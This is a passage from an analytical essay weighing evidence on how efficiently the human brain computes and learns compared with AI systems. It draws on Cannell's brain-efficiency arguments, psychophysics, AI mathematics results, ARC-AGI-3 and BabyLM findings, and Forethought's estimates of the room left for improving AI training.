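The qualification makes this a claim about practical difficulties, which inventors often overcome, rather than about an unbreakable law like the second law of thermodynamics. If practical difficulties are what keep other machines from outperforming the brain, the brain could still be as far from the thermodynamic limit as Yudkowsky says. Cannell's conventional limit is more relevant than the thermodynamic one to a sudden takeoff on existing chips, but it is much less likely to hold over several decades of chip design.

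Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had found Cannell's analysis convincing enough to give a talk on it, organised the prize contest to have it checked. The contest drew more than a hundred technical comments. Four critics, DaemonicSigil, Byrnes, Ege Erdil and spxtr, each won $150, partly funded by Cannell. Gietelink Oldenziel, a self-described layman on the subject, awarded the prizes for new and substantial technical arguments and did not rule on who was right. When he announced the winners, he wrote that he had become "much more skeptical" and that the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

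### Where the energy goes

Measurements of the brain support part of each side's case. *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) divides the energy use of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, between computing and sending signals. The preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts, which supports Cannell's argument that signalling uses far more energy than computing. But Levy and Calvert also found that neurons use about 10⁸ times more energy per bit computed than the physical ideal, a larger gap than the one Yudkowsky gave.

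Both findings can be true of a well-designed brain. If computation uses only 0.1 of 3.6 watts, then even eliminating its energy use would save less than 3%. *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), the paper's first draft, argued that the apparently excessive energy use is optimal once the energy needed for communication is included. That argument applies to neurons and their fibres, so a machine whose connections used less energy would have a different optimum.

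*Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) estimates how much energy a simulated network of spiking neurons would use in living tissue. It uses Levy and Calvert's energy budget, which assigns 17 watts to the whole brain and about 3 watts to the grey matter of the cortex. The paper attributes about 40% of the cortex's energy use to basic upkeep, 16% to the electrical pulses that neurons send and 44% to transmission at synapses.

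AI chips also use a lot of energy to move information. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 64,000 times as much. The brain avoids much of this by storing the strength of each connection in the synapse that uses it. Cannell calculates that a graphics chip simulating a network the size of the brain would have to read about 10¹⁵ bits from memory at every step, over about 3 centimetres. At a hundred steps a second, this alone would take 300 kilowatts. The brain sends only the outputs of its neurons over such distances, which takes about one ten-thousandth of the energy.

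In this respect the brain is well ahead of the chips Cannell describes, but energy matters less to an AI company than to an animal. In the discussion of the $250 prize, one participant pointed out that an AI system as capable as a person could use a thousand times as much power as a brain and still cost less than the minimum wage. That much power is about 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

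### Whether the operations are worth performing

These calculations all concern the energy an operation takes. One critic pointed out to Cannell, in the replies to DaemonicSigil, that an AI system that rewrites its code does not change the energy efficiency of its chips. Cannell believes the brain's software is reasonably efficient too, but calls the argument for this "softer and less quantitative".

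A machine can use the least possible energy on each step and still take far more steps than it needs. Sandberg gives the example of adding a thousand numbers, which takes a person about an hour. In that time a 20-watt brain uses 72,000 joules. A computer that uses 25 nanojoules per operation, Sandberg's average for the machines of the time, needs about 25 millionths of a joule for the thousand additions, roughly three billion times less. The difference would remain enormous even if every synapse worked at the thermodynamic limit, because the brain uses vast numbers of signals to do what a calculator does in one step.

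But the brain did not evolve to do arithmetic, so arithmetic understates its abilities. Carlsmith suggests that recognising objects such as predators and food is a better test of what neural tissue can do.

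## How well the brain uses its information and computing power

Psychologists have measured human efficiency most precisely on tasks where people recognise or judge what they see, hear or touch. They compare people's scores with the best possible score from the same information, which they calculate using a model called an ideal observer.

### How an ideal observer works

Suppose someone sees two faint spots of light and has to say which is brighter. Light arrives as photons, and the number from a steady lamp varies at random from one moment to the next, so even a perfect eye would sometimes choose wrongly. Researchers work out the best possible score in four steps:

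1. For each possible answer, calculate how probable every pattern of light would be if that answer were true.
2. Take a pattern that the lamps might produce and find the probability of each answer with Bayes' rule: P(answer | pattern) is proportional to P(pattern | answer) × P(answer).
3. Choose the most probable answer.
4. Repeat this for many patterns and record how often the choice is right.

For the two spots, the procedure is to choose the one that delivered more photons. If they deliver 100 and 110 photons on average, the difference between the counts averages 10, with a standard deviation of √(100 + 110), or 14.5. The brighter spot then gives the higher count about 75% of the time, and no observer can choose correctly more often than that.

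Efficiency compares how much light, or more generally how much signal energy, the ideal observer and a person need to reach the same accuracy:

efficiency = energy the ideal observer needs ÷ energy the person needs

Someone who needs four times as much light to be right 75% of the time has an efficiency of 25%.

### Where people come close and where they fall short

In *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (2002), Marc Ernst and Martin Banks found that people combine sight and touch almost optimally when judging which of two ridges is taller. A stereo display showed each ridge with varying amounts of random noise, while motorised arms pushed back against the finger and thumb as a solid ridge would. By touch alone, people could tell two ridges apart if their heights differed by about 8.5%. By sight alone, they needed a difference of about 4% with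 the clearest picture and 20% with the noisiest.

The best way to combine two estimates is to weight each by its reliability, which is one divided by the square of its typical error σ. The typical error of the combined estimate is then given by

1/σ² = 1/σ²(sight) + 1/σ²(touch)

An ideal observer would give sight about 82% of the weight when the picture was clearest, and would detect a difference of 3.6%. It would give sight 15% of the weight when the picture was noisiest, and would need a difference of 7.8% to detect it. People using both senses made judgements close to the ideal observer's at every level of noise.

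This benchmark takes the errors of each sense as given, so it shows only that people combine sight and touch well. Their eyes and fingers might still waste much of the information that reaches them.

*The remarkable inefficiency of word recognition* (Denis Pelli, Bart Farell and Deborah Moore, 2003) used a stricter standard, comparing people with an ideal observer that had all the information in the picture. People saw words hidden in visual noise, and the experiment measured how much contrast they needed to read them. The ideal observer compares the picture with every whole word on the list, so faint evidence from each letter adds up. People could not read a word, even one of the five most common three-letter words in English, unless each of its letters was clear enough to identify separately. Their efficiency was therefore inversely proportional to word length, so they were half as efficient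 with a six-letter word as with a three-letter one. Adult readers have this limitation even though they have seen something like a billion letters.

People also lose information after they have seen it. In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (2016), Jan Drugowitsch, Valentin Wyart and colleagues showed people sequences of up to 16 tilted patterns and asked which of two decks of cards the patterns came from. Each pattern gave weak evidence, so the best strategy was to add it all up. People fell short of this strategy mostly because they made errors in adding up the evidence, rather than in seeing the patterns or choosing a response. About two-thirds of that part of the shortfall came from random imprecision and the rest from consistent biases.

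Such shortfalls are common. Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison's review, *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making* (2018), describes eight classes of them, including poor trade-offs between speed and accuracy and misplaced confidence. In another class, people gave the wrong weights to different sources of information, so even the result with the ridges does not hold for every task that requires combining sources.

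### The cost of computing the best answer

Unlike an ideal observer, which can do any amount of calculation without using resources, a brain needs energy and neurons for each step. To recognise whole words as the ideal observer does, a reader would need a separate template for each of tens of thousands of words, in every size, typeface and position. Recognising letters takes far fewer templates. Precise addition also requires precise synapses, which use more energy. A brain that wastes some information may therefore still be resource-rational, in Lieder and Griffiths's sense.

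This reply could explain the shortfalls, but nobody has measured the resources involved well enough to show that it explains all of them. If it is right, and people ignore useful information because using it would take too many neurons, a machine with more computing power could use more of that information.

Cannell's main evidence that the brain computes efficiently is its speed at vision. According to *Brain Efficiency*, people can recognise a complex scene in as little as a tenth of a second. Passing signals from one group of neurons to the next takes about 10 milliseconds, so recognition takes only about ten sequential steps. Cannell concludes that the circuits are close to the minimum depth. However, each step involves vast numbers of neurons, and a short sequence does not show that all of them are necessary.

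Cannell then extends this conclusion to the rest of thought. Cortex that normally processes vision can learn to process sound if it receives signals from the ears instead of the eyes, so Cannell considers the cortex a general learning system and thinks that evidence of its efficiency in one well-understood task is enough to support the wider claim. But a general learner need not be equally good at everything. People have done written arithmetic for only a few thousand years, while animals have used their eyes for hundreds of millions.

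### Mental arithmetic and the pace of thought

Multiplying two four-digit numbers by the school method takes 16 single-digit multiplications and about as many additions. Someone who does this mentally in a minute performs roughly one operation every two seconds. Their synapses handle 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ signals a second, so each operation takes at least 200 trillion signals. *Brain Efficiency* accepts in a footnote that the case for inefficiency is "quite strong" for tasks such as multiplying large numbers, and claims that circuits are efficient only for tasks that mattered during evolution.

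Cannell's explanation in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* is about the board game Go, but it also fits arithmetic. The rules of Go are so simple that a small network can learn to predict everything that happens on the board, so most of a brain-sized network would go unused. Cannell thinks a large network is useful only in a world as complicated as the real one. Leading language models had similar trouble with arithmetic, and djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that people mocked them a few years ago because they could not reliably multiply. The weakness may therefore come from using a huge network, biological or artificial, for a small, exact task. Unlike a brain, a computer can avoid this problem by running a neural network at one moment and a multiplication program the next on the same chip.

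Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, think the brain is slow at much more than arithmetic. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses take in about a billion. A skilled typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. In a contest, one memory champion memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. A pack has 52! possible orders, so memorising one means storing about 226 bits, which he or she did at 17.7 bits a second.

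By this estimate, all of a person's behaviour carries about as much information as Cannell assumes a single nerve fibre does. Zheng and Meister say nobody has explained why the parts of the brain that make decisions need billions of neurons to handle this amount of information, or why people can follow only one train of thought at a time.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that Zheng and Meister's estimate leaves out most of the work of controlling the body, which people do without noticing. A typist also has to stay upright, coordinate ten fingers and correct each movement as it happens. Zheng and Meister count only the differences in behaviour that matter to the task, such as which key the typist hits.

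The amount of information in an answer is also a poor guide to how much computation it took. A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves, so choosing one conveys only about 5 bits, but finding the best one can take a supercomputer days. The 10-bit figure is better evidence of a narrow output than of wasted computation. It would be evidence that the brain is inefficient if another design could pursue several trains of thought at once on the same energy, but nobody has shown that one can.

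### Open problems in mathematics

Proving theorems is another recent task, and AI systems now do it better than people in many cases. djbinder ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to December 2026, during a wave of results from AI systems and from mathematicians who relied heavily on them. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. The solved problems included the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

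Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had found over the previous decade. The AI results therefore didn't come mostly from searching for counterexamples, which takes more trial and error than insight.

Counts like this depend on the list used. In August, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at several well-known lists, found only three problems that AI had helped to solve that year, and called this weak evidence of acceleration. The wave of AI-assisted solutions that followed makes it hard to doubt that AI can outperform the best human mathematicians on problems that generations of experts had tried to solve.

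Showing that AI is more efficient than people also requires knowing what resources each used. The best figures come from an October release by OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company gave 4,000 problems to its system, which solved at least 372 of them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive public service at the time. If failed attempts used as much computation as successful ones, the system used the equivalent of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking for each problem solved.

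OpenAI did not say how much electricity this took. If the system kept one 10-kilowatt server busy for those 32 hours, it used 320 kilowatt-hours, as much as a 20-watt brain uses in eight years of full-time work. With a hundred servers, the equivalent is 800 years. The system would look competitive with a mathematician who spends a career on one problem if it used one server, but wasteful if it used a hundred.

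Prices do not settle the matter either. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, notes that OpenAI reported spending under $2,000 on each of ten problems in August, but not how many others it had tried without success. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* (2026) reports that the company used millions of dollars' worth of computing power on the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward.

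The human side of the comparison is even less certain. Nobody recorded how many hours mathematicians spent on these problems, and a list of open problems leaves out everything mathematicians had already solved. The AI systems also learned from mathematicians' published work, and the figures for each problem do not include training. The results refute the idea that human mathematicians perform near the best possible level, but the brain might still do more mathematics per joule.

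### The argument from evolution

Cannell argues indirectly that the brain is efficient, on the grounds that evolution reached similar designs in distant lineages. *Brain Efficiency* reports that primates, whales and elephants separately evolved large brains and long lives. A person has about 20 billion neurons in the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in thinking, while a long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion and an elephant about 6 billion. An elephant's whole brain has about 250 billion neurons, three times as many as a person's.

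Cannell finds further support in AI. The first layers of artificial networks trained on natural images nearly always learn to detect edges at particular angles, as neurons do in the first visual area of the cortex. A mathematical theory called sparse coding explains why. Natural images consist largely of edges, so a few active edge detectors can describe almost any scene. Networks with brain-like constraints also develop separate processing streams and areas that specialise in certain categories of object, as brains do.

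The evidence is strongest for these early stages of vision, where mathematics, biology and engineering all lead to the same solution. It is weaker for whole brains, because primates, whales and elephants inherited the same basic cortex from a common mammalian ancestor, so comparing them tests different sizes of one design more than different designs. Bird brains evolved differently. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, found that parrots and songbirds pack their neurons considerably more densely than mammals do.

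AI research was not an independent search either, because it drew on the brain. Cannell describes deep learning, the method behind modern AI, as reverse engineering of the brain, and mentions that researchers built some of the first successful vision networks as models of the visual cortex. Engineers who start from a brain-like design and end up with brain-like features show that the design works, but they don't rule out better ones.

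### When a designer can beat evolution

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg consider when we should expect drugs and other ways of enhancing human abilities to improve on evolution. For any proposed improvement, they ask, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They call this the "evolutionary optimality challenge". If there is no good answer, they think we should presume that the improvement has a hidden drawback or will not work. They describe three kinds of good answer, and each applies to some feature of the brain.

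Evolution adapted the body to trade-offs that may no longer hold. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. An ancestor who often went hungry would have had to find a lot of extra food to support a brain that used twice as much. An AI developer can buy another 20 watts, roughly what the brain uses, for a fraction of a cent an hour.

Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, which may not be what people want. The human brain develops slowly, which gives children more time to learn but delays reproduction. Selection stops favouring a longer childhood once the delay reduces the number of offspring by more than the extra learning increases it. Someone who wanted the most capable mind possible would extend learning past that point.

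Evolution cannot reach some designs because it works by small changes to living tissue, and the animal has to survive each one. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, while signals in a computer's wires travel at about half the speed of light, more than a million times faster, but no animal has evolved metal wiring. Evolution can also get stuck with a design that is good but not the best, or fail to catch up with a recent change. Reading and written arithmetic are only about five thousand years old, so brains have had little time to adapt to them.

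This last kind of answer is easy to misuse, because a feature that looks like a mistake may work well. In the human eye, for example, light passes through a layer of nerve cells before it reaches the cells that detect it. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* cites research suggesting that this arrangement is at least as good as the reverse, though biologists have often called it bad design.

The exceptions mostly don't contradict Cannell's narrower claim about minds built from biological cells, but they give AI developers little reason to expect the same limits. However, cheap energy and fast wires are hardware advantages, and they do not show that a better learning algorithm exists. An algorithm that suits fast wires may still be quite different from one that suits slow wires.

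### Does human ability level off?

People's brains differ little in size and energy use, but their achievements differ enormously. One reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* saw this as evidence that software alone can make a large difference. If Einstein could contribute so much more to physics than other people with a brain that used the same 20 watts, an AI system might do better still.

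Cannell answered that fame exaggerates differences in ability, because the first person to make a discovery gets most of the credit. Cannell also thinks human ability "clearly asymptotes", or levels off, at the top. About 100 billion people have lived, so if a human brain could be much more capable, someone should have been ten or a hundred times as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. Cannell sees no sign of such a person.

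But we should expect few such people even without a ceiling. Another commenter pointed out that differences in measured intelligence, like differences in height, seem to come mostly from the combined small effects of many common genetic variants. If there were 10,000 variants, and a person had an even chance of inheriting the favourable form of each, the average person would have 5,000 favourable ones, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ½ × ½), or 50. The luckiest of 100 billion people would have about 5,335, roughly 6.7 standard deviations above average. Nobody would ever come near 10,000, so we could not learn from history what such a brain would be like.

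The benefits would probably stop adding up long before 10,000, just as someone with every variant that increases height might be unable to stand. The calculation therefore shows only that Cannell's argument from history cannot rule out much better brains, not that such brains are possible. Most of those 100 billion people also never had the chance to study mathematics, which weakens the argument further.

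Cannell also conceded that the reader was roughly right to favor 1,000 Einsteins over 10,000 average scientists, with 90% confidence that they would contribute more in theoretical physics and 60% in chemistry. So the best brains probably get at least ten times as much done in physics as an average scientist's brain, using the same energy. Part of that may come from an early start and years of concentration, as Cannell says of the best programmers. But a better way of learning would still be an improvement in software, and a typical brain could not be on the frontier for physics if another brain gets ten times as much out of the same resources.

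### The comparison with apes

Another reader objected that if an efficient brain means AI cannot suddenly move far ahead of people, as Cannell argues, the same reasoning should have ruled out people moving far ahead of apes. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and consists of the same kinds of cells, but only humans have built cities and spacecraft. Either ape brains were inefficient and evolution optimizes brains less well than Cannell thinks, or another species can far surpass one with an efficient brain.

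*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* attributes the difference between humans and apes to language and culture. Cannell thinks the human brain is a standard primate brain, somewhat larger and trained for longer, and that people without culture would not be much cleverer than apes. An ape's knowledge mostly dies with it, but people can pass theirs on, so each generation starts with what earlier ones learned. Cannell thinks this change could happen only once, because a species either accumulates knowledge or does not. AI systems trained on human writing already start with the benefits of culture.

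This reply explains how humans overtook apes without a better kind of brain, but it also weakens the case that efficient brains imply slow progress. The largest known jump in what a species can do came from a new way of pooling what brains had learned, and nobody would have predicted it from an estimate of how efficient ape brains are. To rule out another jump, Cannell also has to argue that no comparable change remains.

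Several readers doubted that claim. One pointed out that farming and the industrial revolution each led to much faster growth long after people had language. Cannell accepted that writing, printing and computers had extended the original change, but noted that these improvements happened outside the brain. Other readers suggested changes that no animal has managed, such as adding capacity to a brain that has stopped improving, or copying an entire mind. Language passes on only part of what an expert knows, and the rest is lost when the expert dies.

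Cannell agrees that digital minds have a great advantage in being able to move between machines, but thinks people have already written down most of their important knowledge. Cannell expects the most energy-efficient brain-like hardware to make copying harder, because it would store what it learns in analogue components that are difficult to read. Current AI systems run on digital chips, and their developers can copy a trained network as easily as any other file. Each copy still needs its own hardware, but not the two decades of upbringing and education it takes to produce another scientist.

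## How much data and computation brains and AI systems need to learn

Learning takes both data and computation, and a learner can need little data but a lot of computation, or the reverse. Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, and training computation is how much arithmetic it does to get there. Children learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model reads in training. This suggests that the brain has a much better learning algorithm, but the comparison leaves out computation.

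### Trading computation for data

A learner can often make up for a shortage of data by computing more, for example by going over the same material repeatedly. In the 2024 round of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on small amounts of text, models did better with more passes through the data. The organisers then limited training to the equivalent of ten passes, partly because groups with more computing power had an advantage (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, 2025).

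A learner can also use a larger network. A network's size is its number of parameters, which are the adjustable strengths of its connections. Larger networks usually predict better when trained on the same text, but they do more arithmetic on each word. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

*Brain Efficiency* compares how much data people and programs from the AI company DeepMind need to learn Go. AlphaGo reached the level of human champions after training on about 40 million positions, or 400,000 games of 100 positions each. A professional plays about 40,000 games in ten years of training. Cannell estimates that AlphaZero, a later program, also needed 40,000 games, and concludes that it matched people's data efficiency. However, this estimate contains an arithmetic error. Cannell assumes 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each,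 which is 400 million positions, not 4 million. The same method therefore gives 4 million games, a hundred times as many as a professional plays in ten years.

These programs also simulated many possible continuations before each move and learned from the results. Cannell thinks people imagine at most a tenth as many per move, so they must learn more from each. If AlphaZero had learned as much per clock cycle as a brain does, its millionfold speed advantage would have brought it to human level in about 5 minutes, but it took about 30 hours. Part of the difference comes from the chips, which need many cycles to evaluate one position. Another program, EfficientZero, reached human level at Atari games after only two hours of play, but it also simulated a huge number of situations while learning.

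A learner may therefore need less data only because it does more computation. It Pareto-dominates another learner only if it needs less data and no more computation.

### Learning language from a child's share of words

*Brain Efficiency* estimates that an older person has taken in 10 billion words, a generous figure that assumes five words a second, day and night, for 64 years. The BabyLM organisers treat 100 million words as typical of human language acquisition. Current language models train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). That is at least a hundred times the *Brain Efficiency* estimate and ten thousand times the BabyLM figure.

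The models also learn more than any one person does, including dozens of languages and the basics of most academic subjects. BabyLM offers a fairer comparison because it limits models to 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another.

In the 2025 round, some models that had read 100 million words did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on a grammar test, which involves picking the correct sentence from two similar ones. On tests of language understanding, all of them fell short of people. One of the papers that Charpentier and colleagues chose for an award found that such models are also well behind children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation. Small models also can't pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, which seems to require reading 2.5 to 5 billion tokens first.

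No 2025 entry in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winning method, though some did in the 10-million-word track. The best results came from changing the network's design or what it had to predict. More computation did not clearly help in either track once the organisers had limited the number of passes through the training data. The Transmitter reports that recombining the data in new ways can partly compensate for having little of it.

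*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Qiushi Engine, an automated research system that produced the leading model in the 10-million-word track as of 8 September 2026. The system found that networks often predict a missing word from its neighbours without using earlier text. If a story says that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box, a network may still predict that the key is in the drawer, because "key" and "drawer" often occur together. Qiushi Engine hid more of the nearby clues during training, so that the network had to use text from further back. This raised the overall score from 42.02 to 42.25.

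The ten public models the paper compares chose the grammatical sentence 67% to 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On questions about everyday physical actions, they scored 36% to 41%, where guessing would give 37.5%. Models seem to learn a fair amount of grammar from ten million words, but almost no common sense.

Wilcox et al. (2025) similarly concluded from the first competition that models can learn robust rules of language from as many words as a person gets, although not yet by methods a child could plausibly be using. The gap in data is therefore much smaller for grammar than the difference in raw word counts, but it is still large for meaning and knowledge of the world.

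### Learning an unfamiliar game

A trained AI system can also learn from experience while it works on a task. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, measures how quickly a system does this. Its 135 small turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If an AI system completes a level in a actions, and the median person who completed it on a first attempt needed b, then

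level score = (b ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains that later levels count for more and that a system must finish every level of a game to reach 100% on it. Only moves that affect the game count as actions. A system can reason for any length of time between moves, so the benchmark measures sample efficiency but not computation.

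| Date in 2026 | Model | Score with the standard software | Score with software that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | All leading models | under 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 70% | 100% |

The launch scores come from The Decoder, and the final score of 100% comes from TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The two columns differ in what the model can remember. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. Keeping the reasoning and summarising older material to save space raised the same model's score almost fivefold.

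Squaring the ratio made the early gap look larger than it was. A LessWrong commenter, momom2, complained that the formula penalises any play below human level and hides most of any advantage above it. The organisers later made the scoring more lenient by using the median human player as the baseline instead of the second-best, but this raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

A score of 100% is also well above what an ordinary person would get, because the benchmark compares AI systems with the people who solved the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 members of the public. Each game was solved by at least two people, but for the 25 games with published results, players succeeded in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

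By September, AI had overtaken these people too. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that it used 51.7% fewer actions on average. The model turned what it saw into logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of the game. Its near-perfect run cost about $19,000 for at most 110 games, or at least $170 a game. The people in the study received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved.

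Some of the improvement may come from practice on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined its rules in an unfamiliar way. But people also bring years of experience with other games and puzzles. After training, a leading AI system can learn a small new game from less experience than most people need. Any advantage people still have in sample efficiency must lie mainly in the earlier training or in less tidy tasks.

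### Evolution, the senses and the choice of what to learn

A person's experience before starting a task is hard to measure. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, while the driverless-car company Waymo needed vastly more data to train its cars. But the teenager has already spent about 16 years learning how objects and people move.

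Evolution did some of the learning before birth. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* argues that animals need so little data because they inherit circuits that already solve many problems, which the genome encodes in a highly compressed form. This compression limits how much knowledge people can inherit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts the genome's capacity at about 10⁹ bits. At 10 bits a word, that is 100 million words, at most a ten-thousandth of what a current language model is trained on. Evolution therefore cannot have made up the difference in data by storing facts, but it could have supplied a good learning rule and a useful starting arrangement of neurons, both of which AI developers might also find.

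The senses supply far more raw information than text does. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a person takes in about 10 billion glimpses in a lifetime, each of which compresses to about 100,000 bits, for a total of 10¹⁵ bits. A trillion words contain about 10¹³ bits. Cannell suggests that language models need so many words partly because they have to learn what words mean without seeing the things those words refer to.

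Image recognition supports this explanation, because people and AI systems both start with pictures. By 2021, an AI system could match trained people after learning from mostly unlabelled images and about 100 labelled examples per category. The system went through its data several times, but a person who takes in one image a second has seen about a billion by the age of 32.

Other evidence counts against the explanation. People born blind also learn to talk. In BabyLM, models trained on pictures and text have not done better with language than models trained on text alone, though Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the design of the picture-and-text track partly explains this.

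People also choose what to learn. They ask questions, skip what they already know and follow courses that start with the easy parts. They don't learn by reading random paragraphs from the internet, most of which Cannell considers nearly worthless for learning. Cannell proposes using a small network to pick the passages from which a larger one would learn most. The small-scale evidence for such methods is weak so far. Arranging the text in a helpful order was again the most popular approach in BabyLM in 2025, but not among the most effective. Models that could learn from a larger model's feedback generally scored below those trained only on 100 million words.

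### The computation in a human lifetime

Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP. This equals about 30 years (10⁹ seconds) at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the rate Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match the brain. Carlsmith's wider range of rates gives totals from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, and Cannell's figure for training a system of human ability is at the top of that range.

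Forethought assumes that effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year and that half of this progress comes from physical computation. Physical computation would then have grown about 3.2-fold (√10) a year. At that rate, starting from GPT-4's 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, the largest training runs of late 2026 would use roughly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is the computation of 700 human lifetimes by Forethought's figure, or seven by Cannell's.

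By Forethought's figure, AI systems exceed people by a smaller factor in computation than in words, because the brain does far more computation per word. Someone who has taken in 100 million words after 10²⁴ FLOP of learning has used 10¹⁶ FLOP per word. A language model that reads 10 trillion words in a training run of 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses 7 × 10¹³ FLOP per word, about 140 times less. Much of the brain's computation has nothing to do with language, but part of its advantage in sample efficiency may come from doing more computation on each piece of experience, as AlphaZero did with its imagined games.

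### Adding up the room for improvement

Forethought has tried to estimate how much more efficient AI training could become before it reaches effective limits, where no change in software, including algorithms and training data, would make a system more capable for the same computation.

Forethought bases its estimate on a future AI system that can do all of an AI company's research. It assumes that training the system takes 10²⁸ FLOP and that the trained system matches a human expert while using as much computation as a brain. A human brain uses 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime, so human learning would be 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) more efficient. Because both figures are uncertain, Forethought gives a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

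It then lists ways in which learning could become more efficient than a human lifetime:

| Source of improvement | Multiplier | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| More data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
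| Combining and extending the best human variations | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| **Total** | | **4 to 14** |

The relevance and quality of learning material matter because human education is unfocused. A machine-learning expert spends at most eight hours a day on relevant study, and spent much less as a child, when they also studied subjects like poetry and history. Even the relevant material is rarely as clear as an outstanding teacher could make it. AI systems could prepare even better lessons, including demonstrations of work that no person could do.

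The brain has other physical constraints besides slow signals. It cannot use the same set of connection strengths in several places at once, as modern AI networks do. Each synapse also adjusts itself using only what happens nearby, while the standard method for training an AI network calculates how every connection contributed to an error. But AI chips have their own constraints, such as slow access to memory, and evolution could develop the brain's hardware and software together.

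Forethought imagines combining the best human genetic variants and then going further in the same direction, perhaps by more than 100 IQ points. A better learning algorithm could be far too complicated to fit in the genome, and it might include knowledge that programmers wrote in directly. Copies of an AI system could also coordinate better by exchanging their internal states, which would be faster and more precise than talking.

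The three items about data contribute 2 to 8.5 orders of magnitude, and the other four contribute 2 to 5.5. Even a perfect learning algorithm would learn more from better data, so someone who fully accepts that the brain is algorithmically optimal could still expect large gains from it.

### Does the brain have too little data?

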